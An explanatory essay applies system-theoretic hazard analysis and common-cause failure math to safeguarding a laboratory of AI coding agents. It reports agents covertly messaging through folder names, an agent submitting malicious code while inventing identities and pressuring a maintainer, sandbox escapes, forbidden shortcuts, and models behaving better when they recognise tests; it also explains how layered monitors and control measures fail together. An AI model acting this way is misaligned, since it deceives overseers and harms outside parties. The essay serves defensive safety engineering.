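A laboratory can have secure channels, a careful architecture and staff with real authority, and still have an accident because of how these affect one another. In 2014 a reactor at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, exploded while operators were restarting it after maintenance. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) explains that an unforeseen reaction was producing gas when an automatic system closed the line to the flare, where the plant burns off excess gas. Closing the line kept liquid out of the flare but also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor burst, even though every protective device had worked as designed.

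### Safety as control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) to cover accidents like this one. Traditional methods trace an accident back through a chain of failures, so engineers respond by making parts more reliable or putting barriers between one failure and the next. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) places the Swiss cheese model in this tradition. STAMP treats safety as a control problem, in which accidents happen when nothing keeps a system within safe limits. The cause may be a broken part, but it may also be a faulty design or an order that came too late.

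The theory describes a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller (a person, team or program) gives commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses commands using a process model, which is its information or beliefs about the state of the process. At Moerdijk, everyone believed that the catalyst could not react with the chemical used to warm the reactor, because earlier tests had shown that it didn't. The catalyst's composition had since changed, and nobody had repeated the tests. The operators thought the reactor was starting too slowly and added heat when it was already too hot.

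Managers and regulators are controllers too, and Leveson adds responsibility, authority and accountability to their control loops. An engineer responsible for stopping a dangerous run also needs the authority to do so, and somebody has to check afterwards whether the engineer stopped it.

### The steps of a hazard analysis

Analysts use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method based on STAMP, to look for such problems before an accident. It has four steps:

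1. Name the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the constraints that rule out those hazards.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom and what feedback returns.
3. Find the unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in some circumstances.
4. Work out why each unsafe action might occur, and derive requirements for the design.

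A loss is harm to something people value. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Separating the two helps designers focus on what they can control. The designers of a nuclear plant can't control the wind direction, but they can work to prevent radioactive material from escaping.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to a research agent inside an AI company. For each command, the analyst considers four cases: it is not given, it is given and causes harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or ends too soon. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) used a similar six-item checklist and found language models effective at working through it, though people still have to judge which results matter.

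### A short analysis of the imagined laboratory

Suppose the laboratory with 1,000 coding agents wants to prevent one loss: an agent acts on an outside company's systems without permission. Three hazards could lead to it:

- An agent has a connection to an outside system that nobody approved.
- An agent can use a password or key for an outside company's system.
- An agent keeps running after the laboratory has evidence that it is acting on outside systems.

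The analyst turns each hazard into a constraint by inverting it. If the hazard is that an agent has an unapproved outside connection, the constraint is that no agent may have one. Leveson and Thomas also recommend a constraint for when the hazard occurs anyway. Here, the laboratory must detect the connection and cut it before the agent can do damage. Neither constraint includes a cause, because an analyst who writes "software flaw" at this stage may never consider that a mistyped network rule or a bribed engineer could open the same connection.

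A simple control structure for the laboratory has five controllers:

| Controller | What it controls | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Staffing, budgets and the rules for risky runs | Incidents, overdue repairs and exceptions to the rules |
| Security engineer | Network rules and the package server | The rules actually in force and every blocked connection |
| Researcher | The agents' tasks and tools | What the agents did, including anything outside the task |
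| Person on duty | Whether a run continues | Alerts, and confirmation that a stop order worked |
| Agent | Its tools and the code it writes | Results, and notice of which systems are off limits |

Drawing this structure can expose problems before the next step. Leveson and Thomas mention feedback that goes to people who can do nothing about it, and controllers who can give conflicting commands. For instance, the researcher might be able to restart a run that the person on duty has just stopped. They also warn that the diagram shows only which commands each controller can send, and that the recipient may not obey them.

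AI agents complicate the diagram because they can also influence the people and programs above them. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay that applies Leveson's book of the same name to AI, points out that a capable AI system can act on any level of the hierarchy meant to control it. Some of this influence can happen without bad intent. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent's code becomes part of the company's codebase, which the agent then reads before its next task. Over months, the tests and documentation also come to reflect the agent's judgement, so its consistent mistakes can end up in the tests meant to catch them.

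The most important command for this loss is the order to stop a run. Mylius's four cases produce these requirements:

| How the order can be unsafe | What might happen | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The person on duty thinks only the research lead may stop a run | Written rules let one person on duty stop any run |
| It causes harm | Stopping the run erases the agent's memory, so nobody can tell the outside company what the agent did | A stop preserves the memory and logs |
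| It comes too late or in the wrong order | Staff stop the agent before cancelling its passwords, and another agent uses them | Staff cut connections and cancel passwords before stopping the agents |
| It lasts for the wrong time | The run restarts before anyone has found the open connection | A restart requires proof that the connection is closed |

In the last step, the analyst looks for reasons a person might give the order too late. In one of Mylius's scenarios, staff detect a problem but delay the shutdown because the company wants to finish its research, and the security team lacks the authority to insist. Carlucci and colleagues identify slow decision procedures and delayed feedback as general causes. They note that Anthropic and OpenAI had both described monitoring that reviewed agents' sessions only after the sessions ended. Such monitoring can't stop an agent in the middle of an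 attack, even if it works perfectly.

### A safeguard in every cell

The analysis shows what the laboratory has to achieve, and the three kinds of layer provide ways to do it. For this one loss, the laboratory might choose:

| | Prevent | Detect | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Channels** | The gateway, through which all outside traffic passes, connects only to approved addresses | The gateway sends an alert when an agent tries any other address | The gateway holds the first connection to a newly approved address for 20 minutes |
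| **Architecture** | A separate program keeps all outside passwords and uses them on the agents' behalf | Each sandbox contains a decoy password that raises an alarm if anyone uses it | A switch outside the sandboxes can cut off one run in seconds |
| **Institutions** | Two people approve any work on an outside system, after its owner agrees in writing | Someone outside the research team compares the network rules with the approvals every week | The person on duty can stop any run, and a named manager warns the affected company |

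A full table is only a start, because several of these safeguards work only if others do. The weekly check of network rules depends on accurate records of approvals, and the decoy password helps only if someone reads the alarm it sends.

### How the layers depend on one another

Limiting the number of channels makes logs practical to review. If each of the 1,000 agents makes 1,000 connections a day to any address on the internet, the log grows by a million lines a day. A person reading one line a second for eight hours would get through 28,800 lines, so reading the whole log would take about 35 people. If the agents may use only 20 addresses, software can set aside the routine lines and alert staff to every attempt to reach another address. Staff still need to monitor the approved channels, since an agent can misuse an approved website, but they have much less to investigate.

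Readable logs help only if someone has the authority to act on them. Carlucci and colleagues used public documents to describe a typical leading AI developer, and found a named role that could expand the use of a model but none that could reduce it. They acknowledge that companies may have such a role without publishing it. An outsider judging a developer should still ask what the role is called and when someone last used its powers.

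Institutional controls also keep technical settings from becoming lax. Carlucci and colleagues describe what they call "correlated control drift". Over months, staff grant exceptions to access rules and remove monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem, and the number of reviewers stays constant while the agents write more code. Each decision may be sensible, but they all respond to the same pressures and weaken control. Safeguards that were supposed to back one another up can then let the same problem through. To prevent this, the laboratory could give every exception an expiry date and make one person responsible for the combined effect of all exceptions.

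Architecture determines whether a stop order can take effect in time. The order works only if

detection time + decision time + time to carry out the order < time until the agent does harm.

Suppose an agent takes five actions a minute, about the average rate in the Hugging Face break-in. If detecting the problem takes two minutes, deciding to stop the agent takes ten and stopping it takes three, the agent can take 75 actions before it stops. Stopping it faster once the decision is made could prevent at most 15 of them. Holding the first connection to a new address for 20 minutes would let staff stop the agent before it reached the outside system, provided the agent could not get around the gateway. Researchers would have to wait 20 minutes whenever an agent needed a new website, which is an acceptable delay for most work.

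### Interface contracts

In software engineering, a contract states what one component needs from another and what it provides in return. The laboratory can use the same idea for its safeguards. In an interface contract, the people who run each layer write down what they assume about the other layers, how they check it, and what happens if it stops being true. The contracts for this loss might include:

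| Layer | Assumption | Check | If the assumption breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | All traffic from the sandboxes passes through the gateway | Every hour, a test program in each sandbox tries to reach an outside machine by another route | The sandbox shuts down |
| Architecture | Only approved changes reach the network rules | Software compares the running rules with the approved copy every five minutes | Software restores the approved copy and pauses the affected runs |
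| Institutions | Alerts reach the person on duty within two minutes | Software sends a harmless test alert at a random time in each shift | High-risk runs pause until alerts work again |

Such assumptions are worth writing down because, as Leveson observes, most accidents follow a change that breaks an assumption behind the original design. She proposes monitoring those assumptions for signs of growing risk. At Moerdijk, a rule requiring new tests whenever the catalyst changed could have exposed the danger.

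Replacing an AI model is like changing the catalyst in a chemical process. Carlucci and colleagues warn that a new model can behave differently overnight while its monitors are still set up for the old one. A monitor's contract should therefore name the model version on which staff tested the monitor. Agents using a new version would run with fewer permissions until staff have repeated the tests.

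The response to a broken assumption can disable another layer, as the closed flare line did at Moerdijk. If the gateway blocks all traffic when it fails, including stop orders, staff cannot stop the agents. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar problem in aircraft, where a battery malfunction cut off power to the ventilation system that was supposed to clear the battery's smoke. Stop orders should therefore have their own network connection, which no agent can reach.

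Frequent pauses also create pressure to remove the checks that cause them. If a faulty test alert halts research three times a week, somebody will propose turning it off. The contract should specify who may approve that, and that person should not be the leader of the delayed project.

### Shared services or separate ones

Some conflicts between layers come from a trade-off between safety and usefulness. One package server for all 1,000 agents is convenient because staff have only one server to update and one log to inspect. But if agents can write anything to that server, any of the 499,500 pairs of agents could communicate through it.

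The laboratory has several options:

- It can keep one server and let agents read from it but not write to it. This is cheap, but a flaw in the server still affects everyone.
- It can divide the agents into 50 groups of 20, each with its own server. This leaves 9,500 pairs that can communicate, or about 2% of the original number, but staff have 50 servers to maintain.
- It can put a read-only copy of the approved packages inside each sandbox. The agents then share no package server, but the copies take up storage and soon go out of date.

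Filtering what agents write to a shared server is a weaker option. Lu and Bengio report that when OpenAI rebuilt its package server and unintentionally erased the agents' messages, the agents began writing new messages in folder names. For most work, a shared read-only server is probably enough. Agents that test cyberattacks should have copies of the packages inside their sandboxes, because they are the most likely to find a flaw in a server. Separate servers that all run the same software are a poor defence against such a flaw.

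### Human approval at machine speed

Human approval protects against some harmful actions, but it is slow. If each of the 1,000 agents requests approval three times an hour and a careful review takes two minutes, the laboratory needs 100 reviewers at all times. With only ten reviewers, either the agents wait or the reviewers stop reading carefully.

The laboratory can reduce the number of requests by deciding in advance which actions need no approval. An agent that edits a file in its own sandbox can do little harm, and staff can undo the change. If 99% of requests are of this kind, 30 an hour remain, which would occupy one reviewer without a break. Any action on an outside company's systems should still need approval, because the laboratory may not be able to reverse it. If nobody answers a request, the gateway should refuse it.

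Reviewers could also approve a whole plan at once, which saves time when the agent can follow the plan exactly but helps less when it has to adapt. An automated reviewer can check requests first and pass the doubtful ones to a human, though a reviewer that runs on the agents' own model may make the same mistakes they do. The laboratory could also run fewer agents. Managers seldom like this, but tying the number of agents to the number of available reviewers would prevent the gradual overload that Carlucci and colleagues describe.

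Giving reviewers more time does not fix every weakness of human review. A reviewer normally receives the agent's code and explanation together, and Carlucci and colleagues argue that even a careful reviewer may confirm what the agent said it was doing instead of judging the code independently. They have no data on how strong this effect is. An easy precaution is to show the proposed action first and reveal the explanation only after the reviewer has recorded an opinion.

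### Testing a model at full strength

Evaluators sometimes have to turn safeguards off. A model that refuses to write attacks will get a low score on a hacking test, but that score is a poor guide to what a thief could do with its weights after removing the refusals. Developers need to know the model's full abilities to decide how strong the other layers should be, although testing it without safeguards puts it in its most dangerous condition.

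Lu and Bengio describe tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access with the provider's cybersecurity filters off. One agent submitted malicious code to a real public software project in an attempt to eventually get it to the target of its exercise. The agent also invented online identities to support the change and pressed the project's human maintainer to accept it.

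A designer facing this conflict can choose among three kinds of test. An offline test with copies of the target systems is the safest, but it may underestimate an agent that would normally look up information online. An internet test with every safeguard on shows how the complete product behaves, but not what the model could do without them. An internet test with the filters off is the most realistic measure of full ability, but the hardest to justify. The first two together answer most of a developer's questions. If evaluators still need the third, they should switch off only the safeguards that affect the measurement, add stricter limits on connections, and get approval from someone outside the test team.

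They should also verify the isolation before an offline test begins. Lu and Bengio report that a configuration error left evaluation machines connected to the internet while Anthropic's models were told they had no access. Trying to reach an outside machine from inside the test environment would probably have revealed the mistake.

### Where to draw the boundary

Most of the problems in this analysis would not appear in a test of the model alone. This supports Dobbe's criticism that AI safety work defines the system too narrowly. He points out that the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defined a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as user interfaces and content filters. This definition leaves out the people who operate and use the system, which makes it easy to overlook remedies such as training operators or banning a particular use.

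Dobbe also argues that a reliable model is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Accurate facial recognition can help a government persecute a minority. AI weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but aviation can use them safely because pilots receive new measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes. He also warns that when software causes problems, companies under commercial pressure tend to add another layer of software instead of reconsidering the design, which is a risk for layered protection too.

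Bloomfield and Rushby likewise say that drawing the boundary around only the equipment or the algorithm causes failures. Leveson and Thomas give an example from Washington State, where a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the boat's movement triggered the device, and the disabled cars blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived. Testing the car or the ferry separately would not have revealed the problem.

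The best reply to Dobbe is that wider analyses are hard to test, whereas another laboratory can repeat a test of a model and compare the scores. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards. They worked from public documents, did not rank the hazards, and have not confirmed that any of them occur in practice. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether its version of the method would apply to artificial general intelligence, for which no evidence can yet exist.

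Evidence from other industries is encouraging but limited. Leveson says there have been very few scientific comparisons between STPA and HAZOP, the standard method in the chemical industry. In the best one she describes, two expert teams analysed the same fertiliser plant without knowing about an earlier incident there. The HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement whose absence had contributed to a hydrogen fire. The STPA team found it with less than half as many people and in less than half the time. However, this result comes from one plant, and Leveson invented STPA. Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects that had probably contributed to at least four major incidents, although they made that judgement after the incidents had happened. The pilot suggests that a trial need not take much staff time.

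Dobbe is right about the boundary, and his critics are right that a hazard analysis cannot prove a system safe. A developer can deal with much of this difficulty by testing the requirements the analysis produces, even though nobody can rerun the laboratory's whole organisation as an experiment. For example, staff can hold an unannounced drill and time how long the person on duty takes to stop a run. They can also count the exceptions to the network rules in force and check how old they are. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that developers publish summaries of such figures and give the details to an auditor in confidence, because a public list of exceptions would help an attacker.

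## Working out and testing how much the layers protect jointly

Once the laboratory has filled in its table of safeguards, its managers will want to know how often something will still get past all of them. Staff can estimate this by multiplying the layers' failure rates together, but if the layers tend to fail at the same time, the estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### The product rule

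Suppose a gateway, a monitor and a human reviewer stand between an agent and an outside company's systems, and each on its own misses 10% of attempts. Of 1,000 attempts, the gateway misses 100. If the monitor misses 10% of those, 10 are left, and if the human reviewer misses 10% of those, one gets through, which is 0.1% of the original attempts.

Let A, B and C stand for a miss by the gateway, the monitor and the reviewer. Then

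P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where P(B | A) is the chance that the monitor misses an attempt the gateway has already missed. This equation always holds. The product rule is the simpler P(A) × P(B) × P(C), and it is correct only if the layers fail independently, so that a miss by one makes a miss by another neither more nor less likely.

Testing each layer alone does not show whether the layers fail independently. A team testing the monitor alone will try it on every kind of attempt, but in use the monitor receives only the attempts that got past the gateway, which may be the best disguised. If each layer misses 10% of attempts when tested alone, the gateway lets through 100 of every 1,000. If the monitor then misses 40 of those 100 instead of 10, the two layers together miss 4% of attempts instead of 1%.

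### Shared causes and the beta factor

Now suppose that one percentage point of each layer's 10% comes from a cause that disables all three, such as a stolen administrator password. The other nine points come from separate causes. The chance that all three fail is then about

1% + (9%)³ = 1.07%,

more than ten times the product rule's answer. A fourth layer with the same weakness lowers it only to 1% + (9%)⁴, or about 1.01%. Halving the shared cause would lower it to about 0.57% without any new layer.

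This is a simple version of the beta-factor method, which nuclear engineers developed in the 1970s for redundant parts such as pumps. The factor β is the share of a part's failures that come from causes common to all the parts. If each of *n* parts fails with probability *Q*, the chance that all of them fail is about

β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)ⁿ.

In the example, *Q* and β are both 0.1. The table keeps *Q* at 10% and varies β:

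| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Three layers all fail | Four layers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

The more layers there are, the more it matters whether their failures are correlated. Dung and Mai imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add no protection.

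Engineers estimate β for pumps from years of operating records. Nobody has comparable records for AI safeguards, so a builder should try several values and check whether the conclusion still holds. The method also assumes that a common cause disables every layer, whereas a real one might disable two and leave the third working.

Looking for the common causes is usually more useful than arguing about the exact value of β. Besides shared administrator passwords and monitors that run on the agents' own model, the laboratory can look for suppliers or contractors that several safeguards depend on. The four break-ins described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) all took place in tests built by one partner company. The laboratory should also look for anything all its agents can use, like the package server and credential that OpenAI's agents shared.

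### What repetition does to a small number

A miss rate of 0.1% applies to each attempt, so the chance that at least one attempt succeeds grows with the number of attempts. For *n* independent attempts and a miss rate of *p*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 63% for 1,000 attempts at 0.1%. The laboratory's 1,000 agents would make that many attempts in a day if each made one. At a miss rate of 1.07%, 100 attempts are enough for a 66% chance. To keep the chance over 1,000 attempts below 1%, the layers together could miss only about one attempt in 100,000.

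Real attempts are seldom independent. A filter that blocked a message yesterday will probably block an identical one today, so an attacker gains little by sending it 1,000 times. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts, and some critics think such figures are meaningless against an opponent who searches for weaknesses.

The formula also assumes that the attempts continue whatever happens. If staff notice each failed attempt with probability *d* and then shut the attacker out for good, the chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

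*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding and staff end the series once they notice a failed attempt, the chance that one eventually succeeds is about 0.2% if staff notice half of the failures, and about 9% if they notice one in 100. A layer is therefore much less useful if it blocks attempts without alerting staff. An outsider who can open a new account after each ban is harder to stop, because the ban doesn't end the series.

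### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

The classic test of assumed independence comes from ordinary software. In N-version programming, several people separately write a program for the same task, all the versions run at once, and the majority decides the output. The method's promise of high reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Leveson later developed STAMP.

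Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million. They estimated that a million such tests correspond to about twenty years of real use.

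Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas Knight and Leveson's formula gives only about 126 if the failures had been independent. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be due to chance. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis occurred at both universities, so working far apart did not prevent shared mistakes. Even the student with the most experience of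 this type of programming made several of the same mistakes as the others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to the one small problem they studied, and they do not say that N-version programming is useless. A vote among all 27 programs would have been right every time, because no more than eight ever failed together. A system with three versions can tolerate far fewer simultaneous failures. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating its findings.

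The question matters again because language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with this. If one model writes all the versions, they may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did. A laboratory that buys two monitors from different companies should also expect some overlap in what they miss, because an attack that is hard for one to recognise may be hard for both.

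Two versions can still be useful if the system does something safe when they disagree. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red whenever its two programs gave different results. The laboratory could likewise block an action unless both monitors approve it. This protects against a mistake by either monitor, but not against one they both make.

### Which alignment techniques fail together

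Dung and Mai looked for the same kind of overlap among seven techniques for making AI models pursue acceptable aims. Three train a model on judgements from people, another model, or a less capable supervisor. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In iterated amplification, people divide hard tasks into easier ones for weaker models, and a stronger model learns from the results. Representation engineering finds the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them. The seventh is Scientist AI, the proposed predictor without goals.

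They then judged which of seven conditions could make each technique fail:

| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak supervisor, debate | Scientist AI |
| The model learns early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak supervisor, representation engineering | |
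| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak supervisor, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes the model misbehave widely | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak supervisor, debate | |
| Checking an answer is no easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak supervisor, debate | |
| Lessons from training carry over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

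The three techniques that rely on feedback are inexpensive and easy to combine, but they have nearly the same weaknesses. AI feedback and the weak supervisor can fail under the same six conditions, and human feedback can fail under five of them. A developer that combines all three therefore gains much less protection than it would from three techniques that fail under different conditions.

Scientist AI differs most from this group. It would avoid most of the group's weaknesses, but its cost is a weakness the others don't have. Debate and representation engineering also complement each other well, because only one of the seven conditions, dangerous generalisation, clearly defeats both. That condition is also the one that the most techniques share. Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general model trained with debate, so combining it with representation engineering remains a research proposal.

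These entries are judgements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". It is also inconsistent on iterated amplification, which deception and collusion may affect according to their discussion but not according to their table. A shared condition may also be very unlikely, or may defeat one technique every time and another only rarely. The table therefore gives no value for β, but it suggests where to look for common causes.

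Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring, safety tests and institutions, which they consider promising because these differ so much from training methods. A cap on outgoing data, for instance, works the same way however a model generalises. But layers that use different technology can still fail for the same reason. For example, a company that will not pay for a safer training method may also not pay for enough reviewers.

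### Attacking the whole system

The most direct way to measure joint protection is to attack the assembled system. The laboratory could build an isolated copy of its network, including a fake outside company, and give a test team the single goal of making an agent act on the fake company's systems. The team should be free to combine methods, such as planting a malicious package and then sending the person on duty a false explanation for the alarm. Staff should record whether each layer catches each attempt, even if another layer has already blocked it. They can then count how often two layers miss the same attempt instead of assuming a rate.

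Adaptive testers, who change each attack in response to the last result, have defeated layered filters one after another. Defences look stronger when they are tested on a fixed list of attacks, especially if the people who built them also wrote the list. In *CivicShield*, Patil (2026) proposes seven layers for government chatbots and calculates that they would make successful attacks 10 to 100 times less likely than a single layer would, even if the layers' failures were somewhat correlated. In simulations, four of the layers together caught 72.9% of attacks. If those four failed independently and equally often, each would have missed about 72% of attacks. The layers caught 47% of attacks from JailbreakBench, a public collection, compared with 70% of similar attacks that Patil had written.

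False alarms also add up across layers. If three layers each independently block 5% of legitimate actions, together they block about 14%. Patil's four layers raised false alarms on 13.8% of harmless requests. Flagging doubtful requests instead of blocking them reduced the effective rate to 2.9%, but flags add to the reviewers' work.

Confirming a low miss rate takes many attempts. If a system withstands *n* independent attempts without a failure, staff can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 3/*n*. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and supporting a claim that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. The claim covers only attempts like the ones in the test.

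### Removing one layer at a time

A test of the complete system doesn't reveal which layers are doing the work. Staff can find out by repeating the same attacks on the isolated copy with one layer switched off. Suppose the copy has a gateway and two monitors, and the team makes 1,000 attempts in each arrangement:

| Layers switched on | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|
| Gateway and both monitors | 10 |
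| Both monitors, no gateway | 100 |
| Gateway and monitor 1 | 11 |
| Gateway and monitor 2 | 11 |
| Gateway only | 100 |

Removing either monitor makes almost no difference, but removing both lets through ten times as many attempts. The monitors catch almost the same attacks, so having both protects little more than having one. A manager who saw only the results of removing each monitor separately might wrongly conclude that both are useless. If the monitors failed independently, only about one attempt would get past the gateway and both monitors.

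Staff should therefore also remove layers in pairs, particularly layers that do similar jobs. Ten layers make 45 pairs, so a small team might start with those that share a model, a supplier or an administrator. A layer that contributes little in these tests may still be worth keeping if it protects against a failure the tests left out, such as a dishonest employee.

### Rehearsing the stop order and repeating the checks

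People are part of the assembled system, so the test has to include them. In a drill, a harmless agent can keep trying to connect to a test machine while staff measure how long the attempts continue. A message saying "stopped" doesn't prove that they have ended, because the agent may have started other programs. Some drills should be at night, and some when the usual manager is unreachable.

The laboratory should look at the slowest drills as well as the average. If nine stops take eight minutes and the tenth takes three hours, the stop order has failed one time in ten against any attack that needs an hour. Even ten successful drills in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence, so a few drills a year cannot justify treating the stop order as nearly perfect in the product rule.

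All these results describe the system on the day of the test. A new model, a different network rule or an update to the gateway can undo them, so the laboratory needs a short list of properties to recheck after every change:

- No sandbox can reach an outside machine except through the gateway.
- No agent can write to a service that other agents read.
- No agent can change its own logs or the rules that restrict it.
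- Alerts reach the person on duty, and the stop order ends every program the agent has started.

Software can check most of this list in minutes. When staff or attackers find a way through, staff should add it to the automatic checks so that a later change can't reopen it without anyone noticing. Major changes also call for another test attack on the whole system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest work after an incident in its own cyber tests. It tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests before resuming most of them.

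### What a safety case must show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It starts with a main claim, such as "the chance that an agent acts on an outside company's systems this year is below 1%", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. Multiplying the miss rates of several layers assumes that the layers fail independently, even if the safety case doesn't state that assumption.

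The claim that the layers fail independently needs its own evidence. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires. They also think the informal arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. Both were NASA researchers writing about the reliability that aircraft need. An AI developer with a more modest reliability target can establish more through testing, but has to ask for correspondingly less trust in the system.

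A reader should expect the safety case to include four things about independence:

- It lists the causes that could disable several layers, and explains how the developer removed each one or allowed for it in the calculation.
- It reports tests of the layers together, including the number of attempts and who designed them.
- It shows how the result changes if more failures have a common cause than the developer assumed.
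- It names the changes, such as a new model, after which the argument no longer holds.

Without such evidence, the developer may claim only that the layers together are as good as the best of them. If three layers each miss 10%, the developer may claim that together they miss at most 10%, because the system fails only when all three fail, and that cannot happen more often than the most reliable layer fails.

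Developers sometimes base a safety case on what a model is unable to do rather than on layers of protection. In *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, Google DeepMind researchers tested whether models could work out facts about their own deployment and reason their way around oversight. They argued that a model that fails these tests very likely cannot deceive its developer successfully once deployed. This argument does not require layers to fail independently, but it no longer holds once models pass the tests.

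Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines both approaches. Its argument about misaligned models rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment in all settings is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that if such misalignment does exist, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Stating the claims separately lets critics challenge each one. But readers can't multiply "very unlikely" by "somewhat likely" to get an overall probability, and several of the claims could be wrong for the same reason. One possible reason, which Anthropic lists as a limitation, is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

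### Models that recognise a test

Tests of a model predict its behaviour only if it behaves the same way outside them. In a pre-release test by AISI in 2026, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs. 凤凰网 reports the figure and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. A model can consider that it might be in an evaluation without believing or acting on it, so the 96% does not measure how far the results were distorted.

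Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that awareness of being tested influenced their choices. It found such signs in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether the influence made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore cannot tell how much to discount the audits.

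*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether models behave differently when told they are being tested. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The results come from one task, and peralice calls them very tentative. If they hold more widely, a test that is obviously a test could understate cheating by a factor of about five.

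This complicates Anthropic's encouraging finding that Mythos 5.2 is less likely to leave its sandbox in controlled tests, reported in Kovacs (2026), *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. According to Help Net Security's November 2026 article on the release, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

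Better training may explain most of that drop. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Mythos 5.2, even though Anthropic's audits found that test awareness influenced it less. But the rates alone cannot rule out that models behaved better because they recognised they were being tested. If a model recognised 90% of tests and always behaved well in those, a measured rate of 3% would mean that it broke the rules in 30% of the cases it took to be real.

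These rates also can't be multiplied by AISI's finding that 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempted escapes succeeded undetected. The product, about 1.4%, doesn't describe any actual system, because Anthropic measured how often the model chose to overstep, while AISI told a version without safeguards to try to escape from a different sandbox. A developer that wants a joint figure has to measure both rates in the same environment.

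If a model can tell that it is being tested, the tests can overstate how well several layers work at once. Suppose the laboratory measures a miss rate of 10% for each of three layers, but the model behaves worse in real use and the true rate is 20%. Even if the layers fail independently, they let through 0.8% of attempts, eight times the 0.1% calculated from the tests.

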